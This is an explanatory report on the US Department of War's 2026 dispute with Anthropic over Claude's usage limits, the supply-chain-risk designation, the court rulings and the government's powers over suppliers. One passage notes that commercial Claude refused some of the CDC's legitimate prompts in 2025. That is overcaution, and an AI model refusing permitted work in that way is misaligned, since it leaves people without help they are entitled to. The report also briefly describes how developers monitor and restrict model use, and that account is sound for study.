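# Government retaliation against AI companies that refuse contract terms

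## What does it mean for an AI developer to refuse a government's terms?

Governments use large language models, the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, for intelligence analysis, military planning, computer security and office work. A small number of private companies make the most capable models, usually called frontier models, and sell access with usage limits, which are terms that forbid some uses. Most customers never run into these limits. Disputes start when a government wants to do something a limit forbids, or objects to having a limit at all, and the developer refuses to remove it.

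The best-documented case began in the fall of 2025, when the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to remove its limits on how they could be used. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026 the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since issued conflicting rulings on whether the government acted lawfully.

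Anthropic declined to remove two prohibitions from a contract, but it never declined to sell to the military, so "refusal" is a slightly misleading word for what it did. The company offered either to keep supplying Claude with those prohibitions in place or to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

### How a frontier model reaches a government

Most of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from the lawsuits that followed, especially the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side disputed.

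The simplest route is a direct sale. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to fit AI into the department's work. A month later the company announced that it would supply all three branches of the federal government under a deal with the General Services Administration, which buys on the government's behalf.

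US intelligence and defense agencies had already started using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a defense software contractor, according to Judge Lin's March 2026 decision, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Palantir built Claude into what Anthropic called "mission workflows on classified networks", where the model processes large volumes of complex data. An analyst in this arrangement uses Palantir's product, which includes Claude as a component supplied by Anthropic.

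A government can also use a model through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and runs the model on servers cleared for sensitive data. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration gave Claude the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Whoever sells the model, cloud providers and the Pentagon both test each new version of Claude before the Pentagon approves it for operational use.

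How a government gets a model determines who has agreed to the developer's limits. When the model is part of a contractor's platform, the contractor has agreed to the developer's usage policy and the government's contract is with the contractor, so the limits apply to the government only indirectly. This is probably why the Pentagon's 2025 demand covered use by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. A concession in the direct agreement alone would have left the older limits in Palantir's agreement in place.

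### Training, monitoring and contract terms

A developer has three ways to restrict what customers do with a model. It can train the model to decline certain requests. It can monitor use of the model with software that flags harmful activity and sometimes blocks it. Or it can write a usage policy in which the customer promises not to use the model for stated purposes. All three apply to the commercial version of Claude.

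Unlike a promise, training and blocking act on the request itself, so they don't depend on anyone's good faith. But a model has to judge a request mostly from its wording, so it can refuse people who have a good reason to ask. This happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

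Anthropic built Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, partly to avoid such friction. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) listed strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment among the models' uses, and advertised that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The Pentagon had been using these models through partner platforms since March 2025.

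Claude Gov keeps only some of the technical protections. Anthropic trains it and has described its safety testing as equal to that of other Claude models. However, Anthropic's published values for Claude do not necessarily apply to it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) examines the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic released in January 2026 to explain how Claude should think and behave. The constitution encourages Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But it covers only the mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic told *TIME* magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

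Monitoring on Claude Gov is even more limited. The monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot intervene or change how the model behaves.

That leaves the usage policy. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one: by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with the model. (Whether a developer could tamper with a model around the time of delivery is a separate dispute, and the government leaned on it heavily.)

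If an officer had used Claude Gov for a forbidden purpose, nothing in the system would have stopped the officer on Anthropic's behalf or alerted the company. Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a contractor, an official or a journalist, and could then have complained, gone to court or withheld its next model. This control is weak, but the Pentagon evidently thought it mattered, since Amodei, the company's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, spent three months trading emails and draft language about it.

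Part of their disagreement concerned exceptions. Michael later declared that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of its limits. He took this as a demand for an approval role in military operations, though it could also be read as an offer to relax a rule when circumstances required it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions other than its usage policy.

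### What "all lawful uses" means

The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every usage limit and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". It made the demand while the two sides were discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial AI models.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, soon made this general policy. In a January 9 memorandum, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Officials have used "any" and "all" interchangeably. Defense One (2026) explained that under such a term, a use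 of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one specific to AI.

An "all lawful uses" term replaces the developer's list of forbidden uses with whatever the law forbids, and the government's own lawyers initially decide what that is. The two lists can differ a good deal. For example, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

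Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for the phones in a large city. The records show one phone at a certain address at night and a certain office on weekdays, at a clinic twice in March, and at a political rally in June. Each record reveals little by itself, and a human analyst would need days to piece together one person's life from them. A frontier model could do this for everyone in the city. If the purchase is lawful and no statute forbids the analysis, an "all lawful uses" term allows it, but Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance does not. Amodei defended the limit by arguing that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

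Later federal policy has left this gap open. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, forbids national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This ban doesn't cover an agency's bulk analysis of data it has lawfully bought, as long as its own superiors approve the analysis.

Anthropic defended its other limit on different grounds. Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but he did not object to such weapons in principle. He wrote that even those that select and engage targets with no human involved might prove critical to national defense. Here too, the government's limits can diverge from the developer's during a contract. The Pentagon writes its own main policy directive on autonomy in weapons, and Trump's June memorandum ordered an update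 to it within 90 days. A supplier that signs an "all lawful uses" term agrees in advance to any future changes in the rules.

There is still a serious case for the term. Unlike Anthropic, the officials who make the law are elected and answer for it. Hegseth told the company in February 2026 that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Abiri, who does not defend the Pentagon's conduct, has a similar worry. He.argues that whether the military may use AI to pick bombing targets should be decided through legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". I think the main disagreement is over what should happen before any legislature has considered the technology. Amodei thinks a supplier may keep its restrictions until one does, while the Pentagon's position is that any use the law does not prohibit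 is permitted.

### Accepting the refusal, buying elsewhere, or punishing it

A government can accept a developer's refusal, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's for about two years. While Anthropic's limits were in force, the department's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. Judge Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public and Hegseth threatened the designation at a meeting on February 24, 2026.

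The government can also substitute another supplier, in which case the refusing company loses only the contract. Neither side in the Anthropic dispute questioned this option. Amodei called it the department's "prerogative" to choose contractors that suited it. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to pick its AI vendor, and her March injunction did not require the department to keep using Claude. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in the appeals court that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it. The Yale Journal on Regulation contrasted what the Pentagon did with winding down the relationship "through ordinary procurement channels".

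Retaliation is a penalty on top of the lost contract, imposed because of what the company said or refused. The practical test for telling it from substitution is whether the company loses more than the sale. Anthropic stood to lose much more than its direct agreement, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. It estimated that the government's measures, if left in place, would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, because they reached agencies outside the dispute and private firms that also worked for the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. The revenue figure is Anthropic's own forecast, and the March injunction prevented much of the damage, but even a small fraction of the forecast loss would exceed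 the value of the agreement.

The test is harder to apply when the government acts only through its own purchasing but does so across agencies at once. Trump's June memorandum directs national security agencies to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that have shown a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. One of those policies is that no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Read narrowly, this policy concerns technical power, which a purely contractual limit does not give a company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* read the directive more broadly, as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. On that reading, a developer that refuses one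 agency's terms could also lose its contract with another agency that was satisfied with it. Each termination looks like substitution, but together they cost the company far more than the disputed contract, though still less than a ban that reaches its private customers.

A large loss alone does not establish retaliation. A government that honestly believed a supplier might sabotage its systems would also want that supplier out of every sensitive network, and the supplier would lose more than one sale. Motive therefore matters, and officials rarely admit to a bad one. It matters more in US constitutional law, where retaliation means, more narrowly, a penalty for protected speech. A company that the government punishes only for declining a clause may have suffered retaliation in the everyday sense without having a free speech claim.

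The courts have split on whether the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing its terms or for criticizing it publicly. The government maintained that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting in public. Judge Lin rejected that in August 2026 and found that officials had set out to make an example of a critic. The federal appeals court in Washington had already identified Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation in an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The appeals court ruled for the government in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation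 Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) also attributed the designation to the refusal of contract terms and not to speech. On that account, Anthropic lost more than the sale because it refused the terms.

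## What happened between the US government and Anthropic?

The courts' disagreement about the government's motive depends largely on who had said or signed what by a given day in early 2026. Most of the dates are well documented because the government had to compile its emails and memoranda into an official record after Anthropic sued.

### Contracts and quarrels in 2025

For most of 2025, Anthropic had a good relationship with the agencies that used Claude. The Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work and signed the July agreement when the two limits were already in force. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that, outside the later negotiations, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

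Relations with the White House were much worse. In January 2025, Amodei called Stargate, an AI investment project that Trump had promoted, "chaotic". That spring the company lobbied Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and Amodei criticized the bill in the *New York Times*. Semafor reported that Trump officials also complained that Anthropic had hired several people from the Biden administration. In October, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated the dangers of AI to win rules that suited it. Amodei published a rebuttal, and in December he met administration officials and senators to try to repair the relationship.

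By September 2025, Anthropic's usage policy had caused friction over surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a quarrel closer to the later dispute. The argument over what Claude could be used for therefore began at law enforcement agencies rather than in the military.

Political dislike may help explain how harsh the 2026 punishment was, but it doesn't explain the timing. The Pentagon awarded the $200 million agreement in the middle of the political feud, in the same month that Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in government. Amodei saw the punishment as the end of that feud. In a memo to employees on February 27, 2026, he wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because it hadn't supported Trump and had supported AI regulation.

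### The talks over GenAI.mil

Hegseth announced GenAI.mil in December, with Google's Gemini as its first model, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were still negotiating over the platform. OpenAI's ChatGPT followed, and in January Hegseth added Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. The Pentagon therefore had other suppliers for this platform well before it threatened Anthropic.

Amodei and Michael began trading emails on December 4. On January 9, while they were still corresponding, Hegseth issued his memorandum on "any lawful use" language. The relevant part was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum turned a term the Pentagon had wanted from one supplier into a standing order from Michael's boss, which presumably left Michael little room to accept either of the two limits. Its 180-day deadline fell in early July.

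Six days later Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the guardrails Anthropic proposed. He wrote that they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. He also repeated Anthropic's offer to help the department change suppliers. Judge Lin described the private correspondence as respectful throughout.

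The two sides were less careful in public. In January Amodei posted a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against democratic governments abusing AI, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. News stories based on unnamed sources described both negotiating positions and quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". By then Amodei and Michael were both complaining in their emails about the coverage.

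### The Venezuela question

In February, Axios reported that the military had used Claude during the US intervention in Venezuela. The government later cited a related complaint as one of its reasons for distrusting Anthropic. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The executive had made the remark to a software vendor that supports the Pentagon's operations, not to the Pentagon itself.

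Judge Lin's ruling does not name the operation, but it was probably the one in Venezuela. Before the government took any action against Anthropic on February 27, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The war with Iran, the other likely candidate, had not started then.

The courts gave this episode very different weight. In its September opinion, filed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual limits barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation, and said it had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Judge Lin noted that the government's record didn't show what the executive had been worried about. The concern could have been the operation's legality, or simply whether Claude was good enough for the task. Michael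 identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and nobody disputes that Amodei cleared the matter up. A second-hand remark followed by a reassurance from the chief executive seems like weak evidence that the company would interfere in an operation, but a commander who heard only the remark could reasonably have wanted a firmer promise.

### Two opposite threats

On February 24, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other Pentagon officials. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or that anyone might have compromised them.

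He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, the department might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to fill orders needed for national defense.

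A supply chain risk is a product too dangerous to keep in government systems, while the Defense Production Act is for products the government can't do without. The threats to use both are easier to understand as ways of pressuring Anthropic than as assessments of the same model. The deadline also came more than four months before the one in Hegseth's January memorandum, which didn't require the department to settle with Anthropic by the end of the week.

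On February 26, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Amodei said in a public statement that the company could not "in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

### The posts of February 27

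At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on his platform Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said the government would not do business with it again. Agencies "like the Department of War" would get six months to phase Claude out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it was unhelpful during that time, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

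A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of wanting to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lawyers call such an order a secondary boycott, because it forbids other companies from dealing with the punished company, even on unrelated work. A firm that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer customer emails would have had to choose between selling to the Army and using Claude.

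Hegseth called Claude a national security risk, but in the same post he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, until the department could move to "a better and more patriotic service". Some delay was probably unavoidable because the military had built Claude into working systems, but six months is a long time to keep using the software if the department believed Anthropic might sabotage it.

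Later that day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### How quickly the civilian agencies complied

Trump's post came with no formal order, but agencies began to act within hours. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its platform for offering AI tools to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that his agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor.

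On Saturday, February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model, saying its use was now "strictly prohibited". By Monday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that his department was dropping Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday. The Department of Homeland Security planned to use firewalls to block all its staff from Anthropic's tools.

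The agencies mostly gave the president's instruction as their reason. The State Department's message said "[p]er POTUS", and Bessent wrote that he was acting at Trump's direction. In court, the government described the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping", in which each agency chose among optional AI models. That account is hard to believe, because so many agencies made the same choice over one weekend. Judge Lin found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours of Trump's post. She found that five others, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, had taken steps to comply but had not clearly made a final decision.

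The agencies that had no part in the contract dispute dropped Claude within days, while the Pentagon, which had started the dispute, kept using the model for months. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quoted Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, on March 17 as saying it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in US military operations in Iran.

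### A designation in the middle of a negotiation

When Hegseth announced the designation on Friday, February 27, the Pentagon had not yet done the paperwork. The only earlier supporting document was a preliminary report by an outside vendor, dated February 26, two days after Hegseth first threatened the designation. Michael wrote the government's four-page risk assessment on Monday, March 2. Two senior officials relied on it to recommend the designation, which Hegseth signed on Tuesday.

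According to Michael's memorandum, the dispute with Anthropic began as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". The risk grew when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, when it supposedly asked for a role in approving operations, and when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned how the military had used Claude. On this account, Anthropic became a security threat over a few months of bargaining, although its product had not changed.

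On Wednesday morning, March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract. He wrote that he had gone over it with the department's lawyers and "I think we are very close here". He added that he hoped the new language would work because he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received Hegseth's formal notice, dated March 3, designating it a supply chain risk. Hegseth had invoked two statutes, known as section 3252 and section 4713, which is why the dispute ended up in two courts.

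The government has argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had been punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Judge Lin took the email as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. Michael and Hegseth may also have been pursuing conflicting goals, although Michael had written the risk assessment himself two days earlier.

Also on March 4, the technology news site The Information published Amodei's memo to employees. In it he called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "just straight up lies". The government later cited the memo in court. The memo can't have caused the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before, but it may have made a deal harder to rescue.

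The Pentagon made the designation public on March 5. In a statement reported by Toropin (2026) for the Associated Press, it said that the company and its products were "deemed a supply chain risk, effective immediately". The formal measure was much narrower than Hegseth's post. The D.C. Circuit noted in its April order, listed on the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that the Pentagon had not stopped contractors from using Claude on work for other customers. Amodei likewise told customers on March 5 that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected. By then, though, contractors had spent six days with only Hegseth's post to guide them, and it banned all commercial activity.

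### Two lawsuits and a slow removal

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. They have produced four main rulings:

- March 26: Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation.
- April 8: The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case.
- August 27: Judge Lin ruled that the measures before her were unlawful and that a permanent injunction was appropriate.
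- September 25: The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and other outlets reported.

Judge Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation, so Anthropic could win in California and still be designated a supply chain risk. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* quotes a post in which Michael said this, and he was right about the law. Most civilian agencies had acted only on Trump's directive, so the March injunction mattered a great deal to them. According to Broadband Breakfast, the government told the San Francisco court in April that it had removed its labels from Anthropic and allowed federal employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

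The Pentagon went ahead with the removal but loosened the deadline. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on August 27. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then sent senior leaders a memorandum that gave them 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The memorandum was dated March 6, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, so the period ran to September 2. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that a unit could also apply to keep Claude for "mission-critical activities" if it had no workable alternative and submitted a plan to reduce the risk.

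On April 2, a week after Judge Lin's injunction, Davies issued a second memorandum that moved the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained it and found it almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The department most likely dropped the phrase to make its removal order look like an ordinary change of supplier, which the injunction allowed, but the work of removing Claude from systems stayed the same.

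It is unclear whether Anthropic also lost its existing contracts. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the Pentagon had canceled them, but the government later argued to Judge Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

### Cooperation on Mythos

On April 7, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic announced a new model called Mythos and a project that would use it to defend computer systems against attack. The company had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside Anthropic could use the model, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together, and Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive".

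According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules around this time for agencies to start using Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's products weeks before. If the reports are right, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest of the department was under orders to remove the company's older ones. The exceptions in Davies's memorandum may have covered this.

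A government can, without contradiction, want a supplier's help with cyber defense but not want its models in systems that choose targets. But the Pentagon had told its leaders to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, and the government gave Judge Lin no evidence to explain the difference.

Anthropic did not turn against military work. In June an interviewer asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said that Anthropic did not know, and that such use would not have broken its limits.

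### Where the dispute stands

By early October the Pentagon had told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It removed them from systems including the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that the military uses to analyze battlefield data. The process took about seven months from Hegseth's post.

The litigation continues. The government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost there. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes its argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

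The court had not acted on the request by November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins. The section 4713 designation remains in force unless the court decides otherwise.

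## Which powers can a government use against a supplier that refuses?

From February 24 to March 4, 2026, the US government used, or threatened to use, most of its legal powers over suppliers against Anthropic. An agency that only wants a different supplier can let the contract expire.

The table lists the main powers, roughly from mildest to harshest. Harsher powers don't always come with more protection for the company. A company gets notice and a chance to reply before it is debarred, but no statute set out steps for Trump to follow when he used a post to cut Anthropic off from every agency in one afternoon.

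| Power | Legal trigger | Required steps | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Where to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not renewing | None | None | The agency | Until the agency buys again | Bid protest, if the company loses a new competition |
| Termination for convenience | The government's interest; no fault needed | Written notice and a settlement of costs | The parties to the contract | Permanent for that contract | Board of contract appeals or Court of Federal Claims |
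| Suspension and debarment | Fraud, serious breach or similar misconduct | Notice and a chance to respond (after the fact for a suspension) | All executive agencies; contractors, for many subcontracts | Suspension usually up to a year, debarment up to three | Federal district court |
| Exclusion under section 3252 | Risk that an adversary will subvert a national security system | Internal consultation, written findings, notice to Congress | The Pentagon, and its contractors on national security systems | No set limit | Federal district court, unless the secretary restricts disclosure |
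| Exclusion under section 4713 | Risk that any person will manipulate information technology | Joint recommendation, notice and 30 days to reply (later if urgent), written findings, notice to Congress | The agency that acts, and its contractors on that agency's work | No set limit, but annual review | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Government-wide stop order | Supply chain risk for a formal order; no statutory trigger for a presidential directive | Recommendation, notice and reply for a formal order; none for a directive | Federal agencies | Until officials withdraw it or a court blocks it | D.C. Circuit for a formal order; district court for a directive |
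| Secondary boycott | None in either exclusion statute | None | Military contractors, in all their business | Until officials withdraw it or a court blocks it | Federal district court |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | President considers the order necessary for national defense | A priority order to the company | The company | As long as the order runs | Federal district court |

### Ending a contract

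The government needs no reason to let a contract expire. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may largely choose its suppliers, much as a private business can.

Nearly all federal contracts let the agency terminate for convenience, which means it can cancel without accusing the supplier of anything. The agency then pays for finished work and reasonable closing costs, but not the profit the supplier expected on the remaining work. To recover more, the supplier generally has to show bad faith or an abuse of discretion.

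Ordinary purchasing powers are less useful when the developer is a subcontractor. If an analyst uses Claude inside Palantir's software, the Pentagon has to work through its contract with Palantir to remove it. The government told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that these powers would not address the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. This is probably the best practical argument for a separate exclusion power. Judge Lin answered that Michael's risk assessment had never mentioned the problem and that the ordinary rules already provided ways to handle it.

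She was referring partly to debarment, which bars a company from new contracts with any executive agency. An agency can debar a company for fraud, bribery, a serious failure to perform, or other conduct that makes it an irresponsible business partner. It can also suspend the company while it investigates. Federal rules require agencies to use these powers to protect the government, not to punish. Contractors may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, but they may still buy commercial off-the-shelf products from it.

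Even if the Pentagon had debarred Anthropic for fraud, a contractor could still have bought an ordinary Claude subscription, which it could not do under Hegseth's post of February 27. The Pentagon did not use debarment, and it would have struggled to, because refusing a contract term is not normally a ground for it.

### The two exclusion statutes

Section 3252 and section 4713 address the danger that someone will tamper with technology the government relies on. Congress passed the first in 2010, because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack, and the second in 2018. Each has its own definition of a supply chain risk:

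- Section 3252, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, covers the risk of an "adversary" who may "sabotage" a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it.
- Section 4713, in the U.S. Code's *Title 41*, covers the risk of "any person" who may sabotage information technology, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, take data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" it.

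Both definitions include sabotage, but they differ mainly in who might do the tampering and what counts as tampering. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", which sounds like an enemy, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the earlier version of that section described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 refers to "any person", which can include an American company with no foreign ties. Section 3252 also uses the word "subvert", which suggests secret harm, but a supplier that openly trains its product to refuse certain orders could be said to "manipulate" it, which is the word in section 4713. Judge Lin took section 3252 to be about covert acts, while the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the wider wording of section 4713.

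Both definitions require a harmful result. The tampering must be done "so as to" spy on the system, deny its use, disrupt it or do something similar. Neither definition seems to cover a supplier that merely raises its prices or ships late.

Only the secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force can use section 3252. The secretary must first consult the department's purchasing officials. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence and a joint recommendation from senior officials. The secretary must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also explain the decision to congressional committees, including which less intrusive measures were considered and why they wouldn't work.

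Section 3252 does not require the secretary to warn the company. He can also withhold his reasons if he finds that disclosing them would pose a greater risk to national security than withholding them. If he does, the company cannot contest the exclusion in a bid protest, and arguably not in any federal court. Judge Lin suggested that Congress left out the usual protections because it expected most targets to be foreign actors without due process rights. Hegseth did not withhold his reasons in Anthropic's case, and the government filed its whole record publicly.

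Section 4713 gives the company more opportunity to respond, and any agency head can use it for their own agency. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend the exclusion. The agency tells the company about the recommendation and, as far as security allows, the reasons for it. The company has 30 days to reply. The agency head then makes the same two findings as under section 3252, and must state whether the exclusion covers one purchase or a class of purchases.

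In an urgent case, the agency head can exclude the company first and hear from it afterwards, as Hegseth did with Anthropic. The agency head must use the power within 60 days of making the determination and tell Congress within seven days of acting. A late hearing is less useful if the agency is unwilling to change its mind, and the company's customers may have switched to another product by the time it replies.

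Agency heads must review exclusions under Section 4713 every year, and the power to make them expires at the end of 2033. Section 3252 has neither safeguard. Section 4713 also bars agencies from excluding an otherwise qualified supplier only because it has foreign owners.

The limits on judicial review can also delay a company's challenge. According to the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, only that court can hear a challenge to a "covered procurement action," and the company must file within 60 days. But an agency can make its written determination before it excludes the company from any particular purchase. In the April order that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, the judges asked both sides whether the Pentagon had yet taken any action the court could review. They went on to decide the case, but if they had found no such action, Anthropic would have had to wait for a specific exclusion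 while its business suffered.

Specialists told Bloomberg Law that the government had never before labeled an American company a supply chain risk (*Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment*, 2026). Partly for this reason, the basic terms of both statutes were still open to argument in 2026.

### How far an exclusion reaches into contractors' work

Under either statute, the Pentagon can direct a contractor to exclude a supplier from a subcontract, but only in a "covered procurement", roughly a purchase whose terms already address supply chain risk. The standard defense provision for this, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), warns bidders that the government may use section 3252 and may rely on information that is not public.

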